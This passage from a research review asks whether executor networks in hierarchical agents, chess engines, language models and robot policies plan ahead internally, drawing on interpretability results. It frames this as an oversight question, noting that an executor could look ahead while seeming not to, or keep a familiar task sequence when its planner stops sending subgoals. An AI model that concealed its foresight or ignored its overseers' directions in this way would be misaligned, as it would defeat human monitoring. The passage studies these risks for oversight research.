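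The 92% applies to hard puzzles that have one clear solution and that the network solves. It is weak evidence of look-ahead in quiet positions, where simpler rules may be enough. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

### Alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a chess network on 609 positions with two promising lines. The network gave each line's first move a probability of roughly one half. Disrupting the first move's destination in one line made the network favour the other, which might happen in any network that chooses between two moves. But disrupting the third move's destination in one line often had the same effect, so the network's preference for a move depended partly on what could follow it.

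Cruz also examined later moves. Probes could recover some information about the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, but with low accuracy. Some of the attention heads that mattered for the third move also mattered for the fifth and seventh, so the network seems to reuse some heads to look different numbers of moves ahead.

The results varied greatly with the type of position. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed. A different head mattered more in some longer lines without checkmate. Cruz says the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned a general pattern for sacrifices that connects the squares involved, without working through the moves as a search program would.

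The case for internal planning is weaker for Leela than for the Sokoban agent. Researchers can read future moves in both networks and change the output by interfering with those representations. They have also traced how the weights extend a plan, find an obstacle and switch to another route, but only in the Sokoban agent.

### When the network finds the right move but plays another

Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead works but its final choice is wrong. They applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move it would play if it stopped there. Using filters much like Jenner and colleagues', they found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten" puzzles.

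About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in most cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The look-ahead was still present. Probes could read the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move as better than the one after the chosen move in 97% of cases.

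The researchers suspected that the network's later layers put too much weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. To test this, they changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce that weight. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before but failed on 129 that it used to solve.

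The recovery rate is good evidence that caution contributed to the errors. It measures less exactly how many correct answers caution had suppressed, because the same change also let the network solve about a third of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions are so often sacrifices that making the network bolder helps on puzzles generally.

Leela's training targets did not favor these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces those targets on the positions involved, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. They think such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a tendency toward safe play that usually works.

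An AI limited to carrying out subgoals could likewise look ahead internally while behaving as if it didn't, and a small change to the network might then make it act on what it foresees.

### Learning from rewards and learning from a search

The Sokoban agent learned from rewards alone, with no planner to imitate, so its ability to extend and prune routes must have emerged because it helped solve levels. This makes the agent more relevant to an executor like HIRO's, which also learns from rewards without a model.

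Leela's training games came from a tree search guided by an earlier network. For each position, the new network was trained to match the share of the search's visits that each move received. If 600 of a search's 800 visits went to one move, the target for that move was 0.75. The targets therefore contained the results of looking ahead. Leela shows that a network can learn some look-ahead by copying such results, but not that it would have learned this from rewards alone. An executor trained to copy a slower controller that runs its own search might pick up look-ahead in the same way.

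### What carries over to an executor

Each route the Sokoban agent plans takes one box to one target, which is about the size of a task that a planner might send to an executor. For example, "push the crate to the doorway" is close to a Sokoban level with one box. An executor trained in the same way to do this in many different warehouses could plausibly learn the same kind of planning.

However, the agent trained under conditions that strongly favour planning, with 900,000 different levels, many irreversible pushes and up to 120 steps to earn its largest reward. An executor that only moves between neighbouring squares on an open floor would face none of these conditions.

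The DRC design also suits the game, since its memory matches the board and its weights spread information between neighbouring squares. But some of its special features aren't essential for planning. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that ran its layers only once per move. Both they and Taufeeque's team also found plans in a ResNet, a deep network with no memory from one move to the next. Removing an executor's memory might therefore not be enough to prevent planning, although a much shallower network has less room to plan.

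It is less clear how far ahead the plans would reach. The Sokoban agent's short-term channels cover about ten steps, similar to the interval between subgoals in FeUdal Networks and Director. An executor whose rewards stopped at its subgoal would gain little from the long-term channels. It might learn only the short-term part of the method, or no planning at all.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have put an executor with short subgoals through these tests. Among the closest work, *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) includes probes on a network trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. The probes' accuracy at identifying the current subgoal rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network, but they didn't test whether the network had a plan for reaching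 that subgoal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that reads an agent's whole route through a grid from its activations. The decoder predicts every step at once, so it can't infer each step from the one before. The same precaution would be useful when testing an executor, but the agent here had a single goal and received no subgoals from a planner.

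Some existing agents already have a component suited to carrying out subgoals. In *DHP* (2025), a manager chooses subgoals and a worker takes the individual actions to reach them. The paper calls the agent highly interpretable because people can see its long-term and short-term goals. But the manager produces those goals, and the worker's network could still contain a plan for reaching each one.

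To test directly whether a network trained only to reach subgoals still learns to plan, researchers could train several copies of one network on Sokoban levels. One copy would be rewarded for solving whole puzzles, as the DRC agent was. The others would receive subgoals from a planner, ranging from a single push to a full route, and would be rewarded only for reaching them. Researchers would then look for the same signs of planning in every copy. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) already sets out the Sokoban findings as separate checks, including whether a probe can decode consequences several steps ahead and whether the agent revises a blocked or inferior route.

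The levels would need layouts that the executors had not seen in training, so that memorized solutions would be less useful. Researchers could give the executors extra thinking time to test whether their plans improve before they move. They could also change the subgoal partway through to see whether the internal route changes with it. Finally, they could probe for planned pushes beyond the subgoal to see whether the executor's plan stops there.

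If the probes found routes in the copy trained on whole puzzles but none in the executors, the negative result would be much more convincing, because it would be clear that the probes can detect routes.

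## Do language models and robot policies plan beyond their next output?

Sokoban and chess are small worlds with fixed rules. Many executors in software agents and robots are instead language models, or robot policies built from them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and learns mostly by predicting the next token of existing text. Many robot policies similarly learn to predict the next movement in recordings of skilled behaviour. This training doesn't explicitly require planning, so one might expect these networks to choose each output without planning ahead.

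Researchers have found exceptions, though only some of the evidence comes from causal interventions.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or picked that word first and written towards it.

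Single neurons in a language model often serve several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate part of the model's computation with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers traced which features had contributed to the last word.

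Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green" found in a different poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison using "like" and wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem about moonlight, the second line originally ended in "night". Injecting "green" changed the line from its first word onward, to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

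This is strong causal evidence of planning in the examples the researchers studied. It is less clear how often the model plans, because they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning ahead.

The result also shows only part of what internal planning requires. "Rabbit" and "habit" are possible future outputs that influence what the model writes now, but the experiments don't show the model predicting how each line would turn out and choosing the better one. The Sokoban agent does this in a simple way when a route runs into a wall.

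### Forward and backward planning

The phrase "the model plans" can mean little more than "a probe can predict what comes next". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a stricter use. They say that a language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

- In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce that word more than one token later.
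- In backward planning, it also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

They use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show why both conditions matter. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably doesn't influence that word.

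A physical example of backward planning would be a robot that grips a key by its head because it is about to turn the key in a lock. If the robot always picked up keys that way, an observer couldn't infer a plan from the grip.

The study's main test uses the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and the models had to supply the next word. The right word here is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The models had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

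All the models did well when the correct article was "a", which is more common, but the two smallest chose "a" every time. Performance on "an" improved steadily with size among the mid-sized models, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. In a similar test, the models had to give the number of dogs remaining after four of five had left. Smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog", so they weren't using it to choose the verb.

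Inside the models, the researchers found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activated other features for "an". When they set these planning features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, the probability of "an" fell. It rose sharply when they raised the features to five times their usual strength in cases where the model had failed, but boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planning features had much effect when the answer was "a", presumably because the models tend to output "a" anyway.

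Planning features, such as the one for "accountant", affect the choice between "a" and "an" largely through intermediate features. When the researchers boosted the planning features but froze all the others, most of the benefit disappeared. A direct effect, in which the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" as a side effect of how the network represents the two words, can therefore explain only the rest.

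The boost also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which often fail the test. These models seem to have the necessary connections but activate the planning features less reliably. An executor that fails a planning test may likewise already have most of what it needs to plan, and a small change in training could get it to plan.

### Couplets in smaller models

To choose "an", a model only has to anticipate the word after it. Hanna and Ameisen tested longer-range planning with rhyming couplets, using 985 first lines that a larger Qwen model had written. The 14-billion-parameter model completed the couplets with a rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

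The model mostly improvised. It started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copied the sound it had to match and chose a word to fit.

The researchers next changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. With the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning by their definition. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the new second line and from the original one, and had the model complete both while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the earlier words in the new line didn't seem to make the rhyme any more likely.

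In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family, and reached a more positive conclusion. They averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token usually changed the rhyme of the next line.

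Their test for backward planning removed the first line. For example, they gave the model "And stood for years, enduring every" without any sign that it came from a poem, and checked whether the model still supplied a word rhyming with "brick". It did so more often than chance. Lines written under the intervention led to their new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words before it. The other test removed that push, so even a small contribution could show up. That contribution could also come entirely from the last few words. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, the ordinary and altered lines both start with "And stood for years, enduring" and differ only in their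 endings, "every trick" and "sun and rain". They also traced the rhyme information in one model, Gemma2 9B, to two attention heads, which usually affected the output only towards the end of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in their larger models. A few features represented a specific word shortly before the model wrote it, such as "night" before "in the night". When they added such features to the start of unrelated stories, the model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase containing the word. These features appeared in a small minority of couplets. Together, the studies suggest that most of these models plan a phrase ahead but rarely a whole line.

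### Information the model doesn't use

Changing the last word of the first line is also an ambiguous test of planning. A model that improvises still needs that word to produce a rhyme, so the rhyme would change even if the model had no plan. The line break is more informative because it contains no rhyme of its own, so the model must have computed or copied any rhyme information there before starting the new line.

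In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models from three families. They first trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's activations. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line. By this measure alone, all three models appear to plan.

They then used activation patching, the method from the chess experiments, to test whether the models used the information. For example, they copied a model's activations at one token from a line ending in "fear" into the same line ending in "fright". In one successful case, the next line ended "someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that took on the other rhyme when the researchers copied the activations at every layer:

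| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break for its rhyme. In its early layers, the first line's last word controlled the rhyme. Around layer 30, control moved to the line break, and copying a single layer there could change 63% of the lines. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The other models kept using the last word throughout the second line, although a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

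These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the effect in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But the contrast with the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample. Maar and colleagues also found that the line break mattered in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

A probe might similarly find an executor's next several moves in its activations when the executor in fact works out each move afresh.

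Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the Claude result in four smaller models of 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding features for a new rhyme word changed the predicted last word only when made at or next to the prompt's final token, where the model was about to write that word. At the line break, the same kind of intervention usually made the model start the line with the new word, but the rhyme six words later stayed the same.

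Jacopin found these features by looking for ones that directly promote a word, so the search could have missed features that represent a plan in another way. A further test avoided this problem by copying in all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends and doesn't claim to refute it.

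### What grows with size

Planning generally increases with model size in these studies. Hanna and Ameisen found that both forms of planning improved in larger Qwen-3 models, with forward planning improving first. Maar and colleagues saw the same trend across several model families. They also found more planning in models trained further to follow instructions, the kind developers are likely to use in an agent.

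However, a model's size alone does not determine whether it uses the rhyme information at its line break. Llama-3.1-70B did not, although it is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Still, in all three of Ma and Rui's model families, probes can read the rhyme better in larger models. Ma and Rui don't know whether the difference between Llama and Gemma comes from the models' design or their training.

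Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell with each step, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. But probes could predict the rhyme word in a couplet well, even though it also comes about eight tokens after the line break. The models therefore seem to prepare for distant words only when the task calls for it.

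*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar drop in two models that were generating random samples. The information in their activations about later tokens decreased sharply with distance, but it became much stronger as the models produced more output. This may not mean the models planned more, because a sequence can simply become easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens from a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan.

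Most of the causal experiments used open models that are now far behind the strongest ones, and there is less evidence from newer models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. In Anthropic's post about the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these sentences describe Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reaches that word. The method only reads the model's activations, so by itself this result has the same weakness as a probe's.

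Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models plan so little because backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to learn how to prepare for each kind of word in each kind of sentence, so it may learn to plan backward only after it has used up easier ways to improve its predictions. The circuits for "an accountant" and for couplets were quite different, so the ability seems to develop task by task. Testing an executor on one task would then be weak evidence of whether it plans on another.

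The usual training method may also reduce the need to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an accountant", it is penalized for that one word, but it then continues from the text's "an" instead of its own "a". A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from "a", which Hanna and Ameisen think may put more pressure on it to plan. The contrast with the Sokoban agent fits their suggestion, since that agent had to keep playing after its own bad pushes, but the two kinds of network differ in many other ways.

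So a language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor guide to an executor that has learned by acting. A number of tokens also isn't comparable to the same number of actions. A robot might reach its subgoal in eight movements, while a software agent might need more than eight tokens to write one command.

### Hidden subgoals in action predictors

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes the experiment closest to an executor. It trained networks to predict actions instead of words, using recordings of agents that had to visit coloured squares in a set order. The training data included each agent's observations and actions, but not which squares it was heading for.

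One environment was a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. The coloured squares formed four fixed pairs, and visiting both squares of a pair in order counted as one subgoal. In the training tasks, the agents completed three subgoals in a row. In the second environment, a simulated ant robot like the one in the HIRO experiments had to reach coloured areas by controlling its eight joints, so even walking in a straight line took many coordinated actions.

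The probes in the grid were right about half the time, twice the rate of guessing among four equally common subgoals. Some errors are unavoidable because an agent's first steps may fit several destinations. The probes' confidence in the right answer rose as the agent's movements made its destination clearer. The network had evidently learned to infer where an agent was going, because this helps it predict the next step.

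The researchers then tested whether they could use these representations to control behaviour. They froze the network and trained a small controller for each subgoal, which changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

Here U is a table of weights that stays the same while the controller is on. The controllers learned from recordings with labelled subgoals. When the controller for a subgoal was on, the network headed for that subgoal and adjusted its actions to what it observed on the way. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual actions.

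The final test joined subgoals in new orders. The grid task had six subgoals, twice as many as in training, and none of the changes from one subgoal to the next appeared in the recordings. The ant's task also used only new combinations. The researchers got a high success rate in both environments by switching on the right controllers in the right order, without retraining the network. When the network chose its own actions, it succeeded only about once in a million attempts.

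In this arrangement, the sequence of controllers is the planner and the frozen network is the executor. The network needed only a signal for the current subgoal and could reach it over many steps, although it was trained to predict just one step at a time.

The researchers also trained another network to find such controllers without labels. Its signals were weaker when tested individually. Injecting the "go to blue" signal partway through an episode raised the ant's success at reaching blue from 23% to 36%. Success rose from 10% to 24% for a move between two colours that never followed each other in training.

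The results don't come purely from predicting actions. The training loss had a second part for predicting the next observation:

loss = −log P(next action) − λ log P(next observation)

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. A larger λ trains the network more strongly to learn how its surroundings change, which is part of a world model. In the grid experiments, λ was 0 or 0.01, so predicting actions was the main task. Some weight on observations helped. When the weight was very small, some networks never developed usable subgoal representations, though the researchers suspect that this failure was specific to their environment. In the ant experiments, λ was 10, so those results can't show what a network would learn from predicting actions alone.

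The experiment gives causal evidence that a network can turn a subgoal into a long series of suitable actions, but it doesn't establish that the network plans the route. The recordings for the grid came from a program that calculated shortest paths, so the network could have learned which way to step for each destination and layout, which would be stored planning. Researchers could look for an internal plan by repeating the Sokoban route interventions on this network.

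The network also held information about more than one subgoal. Without instructions, it reproduced sequences from its training, moving from one coloured square to the next. An executor that learns from recordings of whole tasks could likewise learn which subgoal usually comes next. If the planner then stopped sending subgoals, or sent an unusual one, the executor might continue the familiar sequence.

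### Predicting what a robot arm will change

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a world model in OpenVLA, a much larger robot policy with 7 billion parameters. It takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "pick up the mug", and outputs the next movement of a robot's hand. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations and was not separately trained to predict what the camera would show next.

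The researchers ran probes on 400 episodes from a collection of simulated household tasks. They first represented each camera image as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The probe then had to use OpenVLA's activations to predict how this embedding would change over the next K steps:

change = e(t + K) − e(t)

Subtracting the present embedding matters because a scene hardly changes in one step. A probe that repeated the current image would otherwise look very accurate.

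The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. At one step ahead, the best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 on the four groups of tasks. At 30 steps, they scored between 0.52 and 0.67. The more distant future was easier to predict because most of the change in a single step is noise, while an arm reaching for a mug moves a long way in a consistent direction over 30 steps. The scores improved little beyond 30 steps and fell after about 100.

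As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained probes on the image embeddings alone. Probes given OpenVLA's internal activations did better in every group of tasks and at every distance, most clearly in the middle layers. OpenVLA's processing therefore adds information about what will happen next, or at least makes it easier for a probe to read.

An earlier checkpoint of OpenVLA showed much less of this, and its activations sometimes gave worse predictions than the image embeddings. The researchers conclude that more training on varied data helps a world model to emerge. But two checkpoints are not much evidence for a trend, and versions trained further on the test tasks also gave weaker results than the main model, so more training doesn't always make this information easier to find.

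Encoding these changes falls well short of planning. The probes predict what will happen when OpenVLA acts as it normally does, which doesn't show that OpenVLA predicts what would happen if it acted differently. A robot that always pushes the crate west could learn where the crate is going without predicting that pushing north would jam it.

The researchers also didn't test whether changing the activations would change how the robot moved. They had averaged the activations over all parts of the image, which made such interventions impractical. The OpenVLA result therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information that can be read from its activations. Ma and Rui could read rhyme information at the line break even in models that didn't use it.

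This kind of information could still help with oversight. Molinari and colleagues outline a system, not yet built, that would translate the predicted change into readable terms, such as a mug leaving the table, and let a person block the action before the robot takes it. The system would show where an executor's actions are likely to lead even if the executor had no plan, but it would work only if the prediction stayed accurate in the unusual situations where a person most needs to step in.

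## Do learned hierarchies keep planning and execution apart?

Most of the networks that researchers have probed for plans had no separate planner giving them subgoals. Systems with both a planner and an executor have a further problem, because training can move work from one to the other. HIRO and Director limit this by rewarding the executor only for reaching its subgoals. Option-critic trains both parts on the task's reward alone, so it is a good test of whether planning and execution stay separate without that restriction.

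### One reward for both parts

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a way to learn options, the courses of action that a planner chooses between, without specifying any subgoals. The engineer decides only how many options to have. Training adjusts each option's policy and its rule for ending, along with the planner's choices, all to increase the return on the whole task.

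The update to an option's policy therefore depends on everything that happens later, even after that option ends and the planner chooses another. An executor trained this way can benefit from looking ahead to the end of the task.

The rule for ending an option depends on a comparison. When the agent enters state s while following option o, Q(s, o) is the return it can expect if it continues with o, and V(s) is the return it can expect if the planner chooses again. The difference is called the advantage:

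A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Training makes the option more likely to end in a state where the advantage is negative, and less likely to end where it is positive. Suppose the warehouse robot is following a shelf, and continuing is worth 0.70 and choosing again is worth 0.80. The advantage is −0.10, so the robot becomes more likely to end the option there.

This can produce a sensible division. In the grid of four rooms, options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked them as subgoals. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, option-critic recovered faster than two methods without options. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one mainly to go up and the other mainly to go down.

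### How the division collapses

Learned divisions between planning and execution often don't last. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes two ways option-critic can lose its hierarchy. Every option may shrink to a single action, so the planner has to decide again at every step. Or one option may never end, so the planner starts it once and the executor does everything else. Either way, the system becomes equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with one policy.

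A learned hierarchy is bad for oversight if its options last only one step or if one option covers the whole task. With one-step options, the list of options is as long and as hard to follow as the list of actions. With a single option, the readable plan is just one label, and all the foresight is in the executor's weights.

Bacon and colleagues expected options to become shorter, because a policy that picks one action at a time is enough to solve any task in which the agent observes the full state. Longer options can't raise the best possible return, and they may lower it by delaying a switch to a better action. But a single option that runs for the whole task can also be optimal, since its policy can be any policy. Training for return alone therefore does not reward keeping planning and execution separate.

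The termination rule also pushes towards short options. If the planner always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) equals that value, and no option can have a positive advantage. Training can then make an option more likely to end but never less likely. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes the opposite collapse to the same rule, which can suppress a weaker option before the agent has explored it properly and leave one option to dominate the task.

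### Charging for a switch

A common remedy is to penalize switching. Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage, so that an option would continue if it was almost as good as the best alternative. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) turned this into an explicit penalty, η, applied whenever an option ends. They justify it by the computation needed to choose again.

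With the cost η included, training uses A + η instead of the advantage A. If continuing an option is worth 0.79 and choosing again is worth 0.80, A is −0.01 and the option should end. With η = 0.02, the total is +0.01, so the option should continue.

Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues after each step with probability κ, its average cost per step is:

(1 − γκ)η

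The penalty per step is η for an option that always ends after one step. It falls to about 0.11η when κ = 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.99.

Harb and colleagues tested this on four Atari games. Without a cost, the probability of ending an option quickly rose to 100%. In *Amidar*, a game played on a grid of paths, a cost made options last much longer and end mainly at intersections, where the agent could choose a direction. A cost of 0.02 raised the score in all four games, in one case from 2,625 to 20,100. At 0.03, all four scores were lower than at 0.02. The best cost depends on the size of the values in each game, so engineers have to tune it.

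Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, introduced a method that adjusts the cost to the situation. The cost is the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good:

cost = max(0, Q(s, o) − best Q(s, o′) among the other options)

The agent therefore has a strong reason to continue an option while it is clearly the best, but no reason to continue once another is better. In the four-room grid, ordinary option-critic took 26.6 steps on average to reach the goal, with options lasting 1.5 steps. The new method took 19.1 steps, with options lasting 3.0. An earlier method, whose penalty depends on how long an option has been running, took 68.7 steps, with options lasting 27.3. Having the planner intervene less often can make the whole system perform worse.

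The new method also adapted faster in a pinball game after the researchers moved the goal. It succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes after the move, compared with 18% for a fixed cost. Results varied widely among the ten training runs, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

Ammoura and colleagues also show that the agent can't learn the cost from its return, because the cost only subtracts from the return and training would reduce it to zero. They had to train it separately to match the difference in option values. The division lasts only while the designers keep adding something to the objective to support it.

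### Extra options as backups

Option-critic usually performs better with more options, which seems to show that the hierarchy is useful. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested this by forcing every option to end after one step. If the benefit came from options that last longer than that, it should have disappeared.

The table gives the average number of steps to reach the goal in the four-room grid, with attempts cut off at 1,000 steps. In the last column, the options also ended after every step, but the agent took a random action 10% of the time during training. None of the agents took random actions within their options during testing.

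| Number of options | Learned endings | Forced to end every step | Forced endings, with random actions in training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 963 | 963 | 37 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 | 45 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 | 55 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 | 85 |

Adding options helped just as much when each lasted only one step. When training used random actions, one option was enough, and adding more made performance worse.

This happens because, in option-critic's original settings, the policy inside an option commits very quickly to any action that looks good. An estimated advantage of 0.008 is enough to raise an action's probability from 25% to over 70%. The agent then almost never tries the other actions in that state, so it can't discover that one of them is better. Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis".

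The test was whether each option's preferred action in each square lay on a shortest path to the goal. In one version of the grid, a typical option preferred a wrong action in about 59% of squares, however many options there were. But the options failed in different squares, so extra ones served as backups. The share of squares in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

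In a separate experiment, agents trained normally for 500 episodes. Each agent was then copied, and the copy took occasional random actions for the remaining 500. With a single option, the random actions reduced the average path from 306.7 steps to 55.4 and helped in all 350 training runs. With eight options, the copies did slightly worse than the originals.

In each square, the planner in these agents picked an option that might not have failed there before, rather than setting out a route for its executors to follow. With eight options, it still chose a failed one in 43% of squares where a working one was available. These figures come from small grids, but neural networks in two continuous versions of the task showed the same basic pattern. With one option, they took nearly 1,000 steps, and either of two ways of encouraging exploration cut this to 300 or fewer.

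Liu and Jing also prove that a termination rule trained only to maximise return has no reliable benefit. They regard switching costs as stopgaps, because these keep options running longer without removing the pressure to end them. A switching cost changes the objective, so their proof doesn't cover rules trained with one and doesn't conflict with the shorter paths that Ammoura's team found.

### Does the benefit come from the division?

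Systems with a separate reward for the executor don't collapse in the same way, and some do far better than a single policy. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using HIRO and four tasks with the simulated ant robot. Ordinary single policies made almost no progress on any of the tasks.

The researchers trained a second agent, which they called a shadow agent, alongside HIRO. It had no planner or subgoals, and it drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If subgoals made good behaviour easier to learn, the shadow agent should have done worse even with good examples. Instead, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. It did best when its value estimates used the rewards from three steps at a time instead of one.

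One of the three tasks was Ant Push, in which the robot has to go around a block before pushing it aside. HIRO's planner can break this into subgoals, but the shadow agent learned to do it with a single policy that received no subgoals. The experiment doesn't show whether that policy's network stored in its weights the foresight that the planner had supplied, or learned to look ahead itself.

HIRO's main advantage was better exploration. A planner that sends the ant to different places makes it travel farther than random joint movements would. To check this, Nachum and colleagues built two simpler systems without a planner:

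- One had an agent that learned the task and another that learned to reach random positions. The system switched between them at random while gathering experience.
- The other had five agents that all learned the task, and it regularly picked one at random to act.

Each of the simpler systems matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Combining HIRO's planner and executor into one network with two outputs did lower performance. But the simpler systems also needed separate networks, so this is evidence for keeping different policies in different networks, whether or not one of them sets subgoals for the other.

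### Learning from fixed recordings

Exploration can't explain every success of hierarchy. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchical methods still do much better when agents learn entirely from fixed recordings and gather no experience of their own. In a large maze with the ant robot, a single policy reached its goal in 16% of attempts, compared with 90% for HIQL, which has a planner and an executor. Both learned from the same kind of value function.

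Part of the reason is that errors in the value function matter more for distant goals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a calculation for an agent on a line, with its goal T steps away. The agent estimates the distance to the goal from the squares on either side of it and moves to the one that seems closer. If the typical error is a fraction σ of the distance, the probability of moving the wrong way is:

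P(wrong) = Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With errors of 10%, the agent goes the wrong way 8% of the time when the goal is 10 steps away and 44% of the time when it is 100 steps away, which is little better than a coin toss. If a planner first chooses between subgoals 10 steps to the left and right, the planner and the executor each choose the wrong direction about 8% of the time, so the chance that at least one of them errs is at most about 16%.

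Zhou and Kao tested whether this was the whole explanation. They trained a single policy as before, but judged each action by how much it helped reach a nearby subgoal on the way to the goal. Success in the ant maze rose from 16% to 55%, still well short of HIQL's 90%.

They trace the rest of the gap to the training examples. A recorded action is usually a good way to reach the state that came a few steps later, but it is much less likely to be a good way to reach a distant goal or a subgoal that a planner has made up. HIQL's executor trains on states that did follow soon afterwards, so its examples are better.

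### Turning a hierarchy into one policy

If the advantage comes from training on nearby goals, the system may not need a planner once training is over. Zhou and Kao use this idea in a method called SAW, which trains in three stages:

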